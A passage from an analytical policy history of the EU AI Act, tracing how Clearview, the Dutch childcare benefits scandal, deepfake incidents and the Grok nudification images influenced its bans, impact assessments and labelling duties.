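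The fines were harder to enforce because Clearview had no office in the EU and disputed the regulators' power over it. Gikay explains in *What is the EU doing on AI facial-scraping recognition* that Clearview made the same argument in Britain. The company said that it did not monitor the behaviour of British residents, and that British data protection law did not cover its service in any case because its clients were foreign police and intelligence agencies. A tribunal held that merely creating face profiles was not behavioural monitoring, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025.

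### Who tabled the scraping ban

The 2021 proposal did not ban scraping facial images, although Clearview had been notorious for fifteen months. Amnesty International immediately pointed out in *EUROPE* (2021) that police could still run facial recognition on recorded footage, using images taken from social media without consent.

In a resolution of 6 October 2021 on AI in criminal law, the European Parliament (2021) expressed "great concern" about police use of Clearview's database, which by then held more than three billion pictures. It wanted governments to make police disclose whether they used Clearview, and it called for a ban on private facial recognition databases in law enforcement. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions (Pingen, 2021, *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing*). It had no legal force, but it is the clearest documentary link between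 Clearview and the Parliament's work on the Act.

The first known drafts of the scraping ban are amendments from 13 June 2022. According to Parltrack, Amendment 1287, by the Dutch liberal Sophie in 't Veld, would have banned creating or expanding biometric databases through "untargeted scraping" of social media profiles or CCTV footage. Parltrack's *32 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2021/0106(COD)* contains the nearly identical Amendment 1288, by the Dutch social democrat Paul Tang. The texts are so similar that the two members, who belonged to different political groups, probably shared a draft or took the wording from a third party, perhaps a campaign group. Neither amendment mentions Clearview, and Parltrack lists no reasons for them.

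Some of Tang's other wording reappears in the agreed draft of January 2024. His definition of biometric identification, in the amendments of June 2022, listed features that software can recognise, from the face and eye movement to blood pressure and odour. The agreed draft, reproduced in Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), lists ten of the same features in the same order. The negotiators were therefore still using the amendments, or whatever source lay behind them, at the end of the talks.

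The Parliament adopted a scraping ban in June 2023, and the governments hardly resisted. In the October 2023 note to ambassadors, the Council of the European Union dealt with the subject in two sentences, the second of which reported that delegations were open to adding the ban. The final version, Article 5(1)(e), differs from the 2022 amendments in a few ways:

- It covers only images of faces. A company that scraped voice recordings to build a voice recognition database would have broken the rule in the amendments, but does not break this one.
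- It covers the whole internet and not just social media profiles.
- It bans AI systems that build or extend such databases, so scraping without AI falls outside it.

In November 2023, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade off for prohibitions* quoted text that applied to scraping that was both untargeted and "wide-scale". The final Act doesn't include "wide-scale", so a small database can also be illegal.

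In 't Veld and Tang had each also proposed the measure aimed most directly at Clearview's customers, a ban on police use of private face databases, which the Parliament had requested in 2021. Neither the Parliament's 2023 text nor the final Act includes that ban. Article 5(1)(e) forbids building a database like Clearview's but does not specifically forbid police from searching an existing one. Data protection law remains the main legal obstacle to such searches.

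Clearview is very probably the main reason that the Act has this ban, though no negotiator is on record as saying so. The ban closely describes Clearview's method, members had named the company eight months before the amendments, and Italy's decision came four months before them. The recital that explains the ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 43*, refers only to "the feeling of mass surveillance" and to violations of rights such as privacy. Lala (2023), in *Data collection via web scraping*, says that the Clearview "saga" and *Glukhin v. Russia*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment on facial recognition, both influenced the Parliament's text. The judgment cannot have influenced it, because the court delivered it in July 2023, three weeks after the vote.

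Governments also had little reason to oppose the ban, because Clearview was a foreign company, data protection authorities already considered its conduct illegal, and no police force had to give up a tool.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefits in advance and reclaims them if it later finds that a family was not entitled to them. From 2013 it used a model to give each application a risk score. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why those applications had scored highly. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it could raise the score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

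The repayment demands that followed a check caused most of the harm. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document a minor payment, often had to repay a whole year's benefit or more, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. An early official estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government has since recognised well over 30,000 as victims. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the next month.

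The model was only part of the scandal. The repayment demands came from a harsh reading of benefits law that the courts upheld for years, and many families came under suspicion through ordinary fraud investigations into childcare agencies. Even with a perfectly fair model, some parents would have faced the same treatment. An AI law could therefore address how the tax office chose whom to check, but not how it treated them afterwards.

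### Benefits were already on the high-risk list

The Commission's proposal came out three months after the Dutch government fell. Its list of high-risk systems, Annex III, already included AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for public benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them.

The scandal may have influenced the entry, but the wording is not proof that it did. The word "reclaim" fits the scandal very well, but it also fits the case of SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. A court in The Hague struck down SyRI in February 2020. An official listing risky government decisions could also have thought of benefits without either example.

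In 't Veld, a Dutch member, proposed banning the use of AI in benefits decisions. Her Amendment 1325 moved the Commission's description of these systems, word for word, from the high-risk list to the list of bans. The amendment does not refer to the benefits scandal, though the scandal may well have influenced it. The Parliament did not adopt the ban. The final high-risk entry is close to the Commission's original, but it specifies "essential" benefits and services and expressly includes healthcare.

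The negotiators added an exemption from the high-risk rules for any system on the high-risk list that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and presents no significant risk. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and the Dutch model profiled every applicant.

The ban on social scoring, which was in the 2021 proposal too, may also cover part of what happened in the Dutch benefits scandal. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that uses unrelated data, such as ethnic origin or skin colour, to estimate how likely recipients of household allowances are to commit fraud. The Dutch case is similar, but the tax office could have argued that nationality was relevant, because foreign parents qualify for benefits only if they live in the country lawfully.

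### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Mantelero credits the Parliament with securing this requirement. In his account, the Commission stressed fundamental rights but failed to build them properly into its risk rules. Companies had already carried out human rights impact assessments for years, for example of mines, under principles that the United Nations endorsed in 2011.

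The European Parliament widened its demand for impact assessments and later narrowed it. Its October 2021 resolution called for compulsory assessments of AI in policing and the courts, with civil society involved and the results made public where possible. In 't Veld proposed in June 2022 that all public authorities and EU institutions using high-risk systems should have to carry out an assessment. Members stressed the importance of these assessments in a committee debate on 30 June, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. A year later, the Parliament's text extended the duty to almost every organisation using a high-risk system, public or private.

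The light version that the Council accepted became Article 27 of the final Act. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, so they can rank job applicants with AI without assessing the effects on the applicants' rights. In coverage, Article 27 is much closer to in 't Veld's 2022 amendment than to the text the Parliament took into the trilogues.

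The trilogue also weakened the requirements for the assessment. The Parliament's version would have had organisations consult representatives of the people affected and barred them from using a system if they could not find a way to reduce the risks. Under Article 27, organisations must describe the risks, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, then notify the authorities. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends a continuing assessment, in which organisations track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints, and affected communities get enough information to test the safeguards.

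Article 27 might not have stopped the Dutch tax office. The office would have had to write down which groups its model could harm, and an honest assessment would have listed foreign parents. But the officials who chose nationality as an input presumably thought it was reasonable, and they would have been assessing themselves. The most likely benefit is that a regulator would have had a document to question years earlier.

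The evidence that the scandal led to Article 27 is weaker than the evidence that Clearview led to the scraping ban. It consists of the timing, in 't Veld's nationality and her focus on public authorities. The 2021 resolution came nine months after the Dutch government resigned, but it justified the assessment mainly by analogy with the one that data protection law already required. ChatGPT cannot have been the source, because the demand for an assessment came more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

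### Live facial recognition by police

The proposal banned live facial recognition by police, with three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, preventing a serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in 32 types of offence. *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), by Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by European civil society groups, presents the ban as proof that lawmakers were already listening to campaigners. After the proposal, the campaign met both rapporteurs, and 53 organisations signed its letter asking for a ban without exceptions.

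The Parliament's position hardened. In October 2021 it asked only for a moratorium on police facial recognition, with an exception for identifying victims. In June 2022 several members, including Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party, tabled a complete ban. Breyer wrote that the technology gives those who deploy it "a position of uncontrollable power", as Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows. The same phrase appears in the committees' text of May 2023, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*. The centre-right group tried and failed to overturn the ban before the June 2023 vote, according to a campaigners' statement on EUbusiness.

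Governments, by contrast, had widened the exceptions in the Council's 2022 position to include threats to health and critical infrastructure. Green European Journal reports that France lobbied especially hard against the Parliament's limits, citing crime and terrorism.

In October 2023 the Council of the European Union proposed that the Parliament give up some of its new bans in return for narrower exceptions for live recognition than in the 2021 proposal. Police could search for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, but not for victims of every crime, and the list of offences would fall from 32 to 16. The presidency also suggested that only a judge could authorise a search, whereas the Commission would have accepted an independent administrative authority.

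Negotiators settled the Act's rules on policing only at the end of the fifth trilogue, and the final text follows most of this plan. It lists 16 offences and requires that a suspect face a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. An administrative authority can still give permission. According to the text published by Mishcon de Reya, police must also complete an Article 27 assessment and register the system, though they may register later in an emergency. The Act no longer includes Breyer's phrase or the complete ban it was meant to justify.

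The final Act also weakened the Parliament's proposed limits on police use of recorded footage. Breyer had called this use a "surveillance time machine", because it lets police trace someone's movements back through years of video. The Parliament wanted to allow it only for serious crimes, with a judge approving each use. The presidency suggested letting police make a first identification of a suspect without approval, and the final Act contains that exemption.

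| Rule | Proposal, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted scraping of faces | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Police use of private face databases | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| AI decisions on public benefits | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Rights assessment before use | None | Almost all users of high-risk systems | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
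| Live facial recognition by police | Ban with exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban with narrower exceptions |

Reclaim Your Face called the result "largely disappointing". That is fair when the result is compared with the Parliament's text, but it gives police less freedom than the Commission proposed. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out that national governments can go further by banning live recognition entirely.

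### Palmiotto's explanation

Palmiotto's process tracing found that the Parliament succeeded on rights in general but the Council was decisive on policing. Palmiotto attributes the difference to governments' reluctance to cede authority to the EU over criminal law, migration and asylum. The study examines how the three institutions understood the problem before and during the trilogues, and why they diverged. An earlier outline, Hertie School's *Fundamental rights protection in the AI Act*, describes a shift from treating AI as a product on the internal market towards protecting rights as data protection law does.

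This explanation fits the Clearview case, where governments accepted a ban on what a private company does but not on what their own police may search. It fits the impact assessment less well, because Article 27 applies mainly to public authorities and spares most private companies, yet governments agreed to it. Perhaps they saw the assessment as a minor burden because it cannot block a system.

Palmiotto set out to explain differences between institutions, not the effect of scandals, so the study does not rule out that scandals had an effect. But it suggests that they can matter where governments have little to lose. In those areas, the Parliament prevailed with a good argument that Clearview's notoriety had given it. On live facial recognition, the Parliament had to accept exceptions despite years of campaigning, enough public support for a petition, and a plenary majority.

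### Can a slow scandal be a focusing event?

By Birkland's criteria, the Dutch scandal is almost the reverse of ChatGPT's launch. The harm was real and fell on a definable group, the parents, but it did not emerge suddenly. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, journalists investigated for years, and some officials knew about the problems long before the public did. Only the government's resignation, a consequence of the scandal, came as a shock.

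Clearview fits the theory better. The newspaper story was sudden, and most politicians learned of the company when everyone else did. But the harm was spread thinly over anyone whose face was online. The timing is also a problem, because the theory concerns effects within two years, and in 't Veld and Tang tabled the scraping ban almost two and a half years after the story. Counting the two years from Italy's decision in February 2022 would solve this, but if every fine counts as a new event, the theory can explain nearly any date.

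Kingdon's account also includes feedback on existing programmes, which fits such cases better. An inquiry into a benefits office is one example of this feedback, and a regulator's finding that current law has failed to stop a company is another. Feedback can build up for years and does not depend on one burst of attention, so it suits a law that took three years to negotiate.

The coalition framework also includes a path for slow change, called learning. The campaign against facial recognition looks more like an advocacy coalition than anything in the dispute over foundation models. It claimed 80 member groups by 2023, worked on one policy core belief for years, and had allies in several political groups who tabled matching amendments. Those allies could cite Clearview as an example that nobody in the Council wanted to defend.

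## Deepfakes and the labelling rules

The AI Act has two rules on synthetic media. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, to disclose that an image, recording or video is a deepfake. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply the system, to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. If an advertising agency publishes a fake video of a minister, the agency must tell viewers it is fake, and the supplier of the video generator must ensure the file is marked.

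The Commission's 2021 proposal included the disclosure duty. The earliest known version of the marking duty dates from October 2023, after several deepfakes had made headlines around the world.

| Date | Event | Stage of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, posts AI images of Donald Trump being arrested. Days later, a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat goes viral. | The Parliament's committees are drafting their text. |
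| May 2023 | A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spreads on social media. | The committees have voted, but the full Parliament has not. |
| September 2023 | In Almendralejo, a town in Spain, families learn that boys have used an app to make fake nude images of more than 20 schoolgirls. | Trilogues are under way. |
| September 2023 | Two days before Slovakia's election, a fake recording appears in which a party leader and a journalist discuss rigging the vote. | The third trilogue is days away. |
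| January 2024 | Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift draw tens of millions of views on the social network X. | Negotiators have made their deal, but the Parliament has not yet approved it. |

### The duty to disclose a deepfake

Article 52(3) of the 2021 proposal required anyone who used AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content was artificial. The rule covered images, audio and video that closely resembled real people, things, places or events and could pass as authentic. Fernandez, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, was surprised that the proposal dealt with deepfakes at all and called the rule a first attempt to regulate them at EU level.

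The idea of a duty to disclose deepfakes was slightly older than the proposal, so none of the events of 2023 can have introduced it. *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Łabuz, 2023) reports that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had said at the start of 2021 that disclosure rules should generally cover deepfakes, because people could use them for blackmail, fake news reports and election interference. Deepfakes had been circulating since 2017, so the committee did not need a particular scandal to see the problem.

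The images of Trump and the Pope did not lead lawmakers to move deepfakes into a stricter tier of the Act. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had suggested treating deepfakes as high-risk in September 2021, and the Parliament's rapporteurs had proposed the same for deepfakes of real people in April 2022. But the Parliament's position of June 2023, adopted less than three months after the images appeared, left deepfakes in the tier with only transparency duties.

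The Parliament rewrote the disclosure duty that spring. Its new definition covered only content showing people "appearing to say or do things they did not say or do". That fits the images of Trump and the Pope, but it is weak evidence that they inspired the change, because in June 2022 the Parliament's culture committee had already proposed a definition limited to people.

The Pentagon picture is a better test, because it exposed a flaw in the Parliament's new definition while members could still fix it. Łabuz notes that the picture briefly pushed down share prices in New York, and that it contained no people. It was therefore not a deepfake under that definition. The full Parliament still adopted the definition about three weeks after the picture spread. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 134* shows that the final Act again covers objects, places and events. The picture may have helped to restore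 them, but the negotiators only had to return to the Commission's wording, which the Digital Services Act had also used in 2022.

| | Proposal, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a deepfake show? | People, objects, places or events | Only people | People, objects, places or events |
| Does the depicted person's consent matter? | No | Yes, disclosure applies only without it | No |
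| Must the label name whoever made the content? | No | Where possible | No |
| What about art and satire? | Exempt where free expression requires it | A less intrusive disclosure | A less intrusive disclosure |
| Does the rule cover text? | No | Yes, but the definition of a deepfake left it out | Yes, under a separate rule |

The Parliament's main lasting additions were the treatment of art and the inclusion of text. Łabuz had criticised the Parliament for mentioning text in the disclosure duty but not in the definition, and preferred a separate provision, which the final Act includes. Under it, deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

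That exception closely resembles the one that Tudorache's political group proposed in June 2022 for the high-risk entry on AI-written text. The Parliament later dropped that entry. So the part of the disclosure duty that looks most like a response to ChatGPT has roots in a debate from before ChatGPT's launch.

### The duty to mark AI output

A disclosure written for people is easily lost. Higgins said in his post that he was making pictures of Trump's arrest, but other users shared the pictures without his words. A mark in the file or the pixels can stay with the image when it is shared. Providers can attach metadata about the file's origin or add a watermark, a pattern that software can detect but people do not notice.

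Neither the Council's general approach nor the Parliament's Article 28b required providers to mark AI output. The Council of the European Union put the idea to member states' ambassadors in its note of 17 October 2023, to reinforce the existing transparency duties. Providers of AI systems would have to ensure that people could detect their output as "artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions would have to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as feasible, and all four adjectives are still in the law. The presidency wanted neutral wording because no method for marking text was settled yet.

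Six weeks later, in its draft articles of 28 November, the Council of the European Union moved the duty to providers of general-purpose AI models, alongside their duties on documentation and copyright. It also added a requirement that the marks be "machine-readable". Under this draft, the developer of a general-purpose image model would have had to mark the model's pictures, but a company selling a specialised voice-cloning tool might have had no such duty, because its model could do only one thing.

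The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December reversed the move. It replaces the duty with a note in brackets that the provision on watermarking "has been moved to Art. 52", which already contained the disclosure duty. The final wording applies to providers of AI systems, "including general-purpose AI systems", so it also covers the voice-cloning company.

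Moving the paragraph to Article 52 also kept the marking duty for companies that offer open-source image generators. The December compromise would have exempted open-source models from most of the duties for general-purpose models, including the marking duty, but its exemption for open-source *systems* did not cover the title of the Act that contained Article 52. None of the deepfake scandals happened between the two drafts, so the change looks like a routine legal correction.

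| Text | Who has to mark the output? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Providers of AI systems that generate content | Effects on the "information ecosystem" |
| 28 November 2023 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | None specific to marking |
| 6 December 2023 | Duty moved to Article 52 | Disinformation and elections, in a recital |
| Final Act | Providers of AI systems that generate content | Trust in the "information ecosystem", in a recital |

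The duty also gained exceptions between the December compromise and publication. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the final wording, which exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. A spelling checker, for example, does not have to watermark a corrected letter. Providers may also consider the cost of marking.

### Did a scandal prompt the marking duty?

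The images of Trump and the Pope probably did not change the text of the Act. Members of the Parliament had an early opportunity to respond to them when they wrote rules for generative AI in April 2023, but those rules did not require providers to mark files.

The timing fits the events in Almendralejo and Slovakia much better. The presidency discussed its ideas with governments between 4 and 12 October, days after the Slovak election and a few weeks after the news from Almendralejo. Spain held the presidency, and the Almendralejo scandal dominated the Spanish news, so the officials who wrote the October note almost certainly knew about it.

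The marking duty would have done little for the girls in Almendralejo, because their classmates knew the pictures were fake and the harm came from making and sharing them. The disclosure duty would not have helped either, since the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A ban on apps that make such pictures would have been a more natural response to this case, and lawmakers adopted one in 2026 after the Grok images. Łabuz had argued in October 2023 that sexual deepfakes needed a direct ban.

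The Slovak recording matches the October note more closely. Marking might have helped journalists to expose it, and the note elsewhere gives "massive disinformation" that harms democracy as an example of systemic risk. But the presidency's passage on marking mentions no specific incident, and neither do the November draft article or the December recitals. Members of the Parliament may have mentioned the recording or the pictures in speeches, but the famous fakes of 2023 were convenient examples, so a speech would be weak evidence that they influenced the wording. A reference to Slovakia in a restricted note from that October would be much stronger evidence.

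EU policy on disinformation is a better-documented source of the labelling rules. The Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may have to take against systemic risks. A platform has to recognise a deepfake before it can label it, which is much easier if the image generator has added a mark. A recital in the December compromise describes the duties to enable detection and disclosure as "particularly relevant" to carrying out the Digital Services Act, and mentions risks to elections and public debate.

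The word "interoperable" also supports this explanation. A social network needs marks that it can read whichever generator a user chose, whereas a company that wants to recognise only its own pictures can use a secret format. The interoperability requirement was there from the October note onwards. In June 2023 Commission vice-president Věra Jourová had also asked companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code on disinformation to recognise and label AI-generated content.

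Industry pledges are the other likely source. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the US government that they would develop watermarks or similar tools for AI-generated audio and images, which made it hard for them to say that marking was impossible. But the pledge did not cover text, which the EU rule does, and the October note shares no distinctive phrase with it. The pledge probably did more to weaken opposition than to shape the wording. The pause letter's signatories, some of their critics and the executives who attacked Article 28b already supported watermarks or labels.

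Existing law therefore already gave the marking duty a purpose, the proposal was familiar, and few openly opposed it. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the solution were both ready before September 2023, and the negotiations on foundation models gave the presidency an opportunity to combine them. The Slovak recording may have made the presidency more eager to do so, but on the available evidence, the duty could easily have appeared in the same month without it.

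### The Taylor Swift images

The deepfake images of Taylor Swift came too late to have any visible effect on the text of the AI Act. Negotiators had settled the rules on synthetic content in December 2023. The full draft agreement leaked on 22 January 2024, just before the images spread, and already contained both labelling duties. The final Act does not ban sexual deepfakes.

Lawmakers were dealing with sexual deepfakes in a different law. In March 2022, the Commission had proposed a directive on violence against women that would make it a crime to produce and share them without consent. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the directive on 6 February 2024, less than two weeks after the images appeared. The provision was almost two years old by then, so at most the images may have helped to secure agreement on the directive as a whole.

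### The rules in late 2026

Both labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had more time to comply with the marking duty. The Parliament wanted an earlier deadline for these providers than the Commission and the Council did, and in its note of April 2026 the Council of the European Union asked the ambassadors whether they could accept a "slightly shorter" period. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the published text of the Digital Omnibus, set the date at 2 December 2026, one month after the Parliament's choice and two months before the Council's. The date was a compromise, so no incident is needed to explain it. According to a recital, providers needed time to adapt "without disrupting the market".

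The deadline has passed, and a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply with the labelling rules. Six independent experts wrote it between September 2025 and June 2026, with more than 187 participants. One section covers how providers should mark content and make it detectable, and the other covers how deployers should label deepfakes and text. Deployers can use an optional EU icon, which comes in three versions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that providers who follow the code generally have to combine several layers of marking, which should make the marks harder to remove. The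 Commission published separate guidelines on 20 July 2026 to explain the law itself.

The code has limited legal force. Following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, so the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve it through an implementing act. The Commission and the AI Board assess only whether the code is adequate, and it has formally passed that assessment, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

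In 2023, the presidency saw no settled method for labelling text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and several other large providers are now introducing text watermarks to comply with the Act. Anthropic's method slightly influences which words the model chooses. It adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can work. Suppose that, before each token, software uses a secret key to divide the possible choices into two equal groups, and the model slightly favours one of them. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from the favoured group by chance, with a standard deviation of:

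√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

If the watermark raises the share to 65%, the count becomes 130, more than four standard deviations above the number expected by chance. A detector with the key can then identify the text as artificial with fair confidence. In a 20-token text, the same watermark gives a count of 13 instead of 10, which often happens by chance. Favouring the group more strongly could compensate, but it would restrict the model's choice of words.

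Critics of the code argued that any influence on word choice must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with large providers, the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

Marks also have to reach the people who see the content. Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Politico that providers will need to work with platforms to display them. Łabuz warned in 2023 that the disclosure duty would miss many malicious deepfakes because the people most intent on deceiving others have the least reason to cooperate. Whoever made the Slovak recording, for example, would have been unlikely to label it. Marking by the provider does not depend on the honesty of the person who publishes the content,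 but it fails if that person removes the mark or uses a tool whose maker ignores the law.

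## The Grok images and the 2026 ban on nudification

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used its AI assistant, Grok, to make sexual images of real women and sometimes of children. The AI Act now bans AI systems that make such images without the depicted person's consent, a practice known as nudification. Of the events linked to the Act, the Grok images have the best-documented effect on its text, because governments recorded their reasons during the negotiations.

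Estimates of the scale are rough. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, writes that users made millions of such images within a few days. Stieffatre, in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*, attributes the images to several thousand users. Neither gives a source for the figure. Together, the figures imply that the average user made hundreds of images within about a week, which suggests that at least one figure is quite inaccurate.

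The Grok images come closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than ChatGPT or the open letters do. They appeared suddenly, they harmed a definable group, and officials could see them on X at the same time as everyone else. Whether they meet the criterion of rarity is doubtful, because schoolboys in Almendralejo had already used an app to make fake nude images of classmates in 2023. This time, however, a large social network was offering the function to its own users.

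European authorities first used existing laws. The Commission opened a formal investigation into X and Grok in January, as The Record reports, and French investigators searched X's Paris office on 3 February as part of a wider case. A new ban required legislation, and a bill that could be amended to include it was already in progress.

### The proposal of November 2025

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, some weeks before the images spread. The bill was meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems, and was not a response to an incident. According to the Council of the European Union, it followed a request EU leaders made in October 2024, after reports on the single market and Europe's competitiveness by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi.

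The Commission's proposal contained no ban on nudification. The four-column document of 17 April 2026 covers the subject in thirteen rows (64g to 64s). The first nine contain the Council's text and the last four the Parliament's, while the Commission's column is empty in all thirteen. The claim that Grok led to the ban passes its hoop test because the provision was absent from the last draft before the event.

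The timing was partly luck. A year earlier, governments would have had no amending bill to attach a ban to.

### Spain's red line

Spain made the earliest proposal with a known date. The Government of Spain's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) dates it to January and gives the Grok images as the reason. On 4 February, Bertuzzi's *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (2026) reported that France, Ireland and Slovenia also supported the idea, but that there might be legal limits on adding a new prohibition to this bill.

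Stieffatre reports that Spain and France put similar wording into a Council working document dated 11 February. They wanted to ban systems "intended to generate, modify or reproduce sexually explicit content" or nude pictures where this went against a person's dignity, sexual integrity or consent. France also wanted to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, was slow to take this up. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes the presidency's next draft as mainly concerned with the powers of the AI Office and the testing of AI in real conditions, and does not mention a ban. Governments had until 26 February to comment on that draft, and 21 of them did. Spain's entry in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the compilation of their comments, begins: "The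 proposal remains in place. Red line". It goes on to explain that Spain considers a new prohibition necessary after the "mass dissemination of non-consensual intimate content" generated by Grok. (Spain dates this to December 2024, presumably a slip for 2025.)

This evidence that an incident changed the text is about as direct as legislative records provide. Spain named the event as the reason for the clause in a comment written before anyone knew whether the ban would succeed, and the compilation containing that comment was a restricted working paper. No such document links the marking duty to the fake Slovak recording, or the scraping ban to Clearview.

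France gave a different kind of reason and did not mention Grok in its written comments. It argued that criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done and cannot keep a tool off the market, while the Digital Services Act covers the spread of abuse material on large platforms but not its creation. This argument would have been just as valid in 2024, though Grok may explain why France made it in February 2026.

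Other governments were divided, more over procedure than over the aim:

- Ireland supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.
- Slovenia supported it but warned against duplicating EU laws that already covered the subject.
- Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the bill, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to say whether the ban could go into it.
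- Finland objected to adding prohibited practices at all, because this could push the bill's adoption dangerously close to August.

The Council of the European Union probably added the ban to its text in the second week of March. Its third presidency draft, circulated on 5 March, lacks recitals 6a to 6c, which explain the ban in the April compromise. The ambassadors agreed their mandate, which included the ban, on 13 March, roughly ten weeks after the images began to spread.

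### The two March versions

The Parliament was also working on a ban. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that political groups disagreed over whether to add an explicit ban to the bill after the Grok images. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* gives most of the credit to Michael McNamara, an Irish member and one of the Parliament's negotiators on the bill. The Brussels Times' *EU set to ban AI tools that generate nude images without consent* gives Spain the leading role among governments. Both accounts can be right, since each institution needed someone to push the idea. The Parliament's committees voted on 18 March and the full Parliament on 25 March.

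| Text | Which systems would it ban? | Does it cover child abuse material? | What safeguards would keep a general system legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, February | Those "designed to" make such content | Yes | None needed |
| Spain, late February | Those that make such content, if significant harm results or is likely | Not separately | Not specified |
| Council, 13 March | Those "capable of" making it | Yes | "Effective" ones that "reliably prevent" it |
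| Parliament, 25 March | Those that make it | Not separately | "Effective safety measures" |
| Presidency compromise, 17 April | Those that make it | Yes | "Reasonable, proportionate and effective", with "adequate" as an alternative to "effective" |
| Final law | Those that make it | Yes | "Reasonable and adequate" ones |

The French wording would probably have missed Grok, because it covered systems "designed to" produce such images and Grok is a general assistant that would make them on request. The ban would mainly have hit specialised apps like the one in Almendralejo. The Council's mandate closed that gap. It counted a system as capable of making the images if that was its intended purpose, or if they were a "reasonably foreseeable reproducible outcome" that needed no significant technical modification and the system lacked effective safeguards. The second condition describes Grok well,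 and it is the best evidence in the wording itself, as opposed to the stated reasons, that the Grok incident affected the ban.

The Council also dropped Spain's condition that the image cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. It made consent the test instead, and required it to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", wording close to that of EU data protection law. The Parliament's version required only "consent", did not cover audio, and exempted both providers and users of systems with effective safety measures. It also explicitly allowed companies to continue developing the underlying capabilities.

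### The April compromise

By 17 April, negotiators had agreed that the law should ban both kinds of system and that the ban should be narrow enough to spare harmless ones. The final wording was still open, so the rows were still yellow. The draft agreement column referred to a compromise text in Part II of the annex, and the Council of the European Union asked ambassadors whether they could accept it.

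The mandate had banned a system "capable of" generating or manipulating the images, while the compromise banned one that "generates or manipulates" them. The new wording clarified the ban more than it weakened it, because the mandate had already limited "capable" to the same two cases. Without that limit, the mandate's wording could have covered almost any image generator, since almost all of them can produce nudity.

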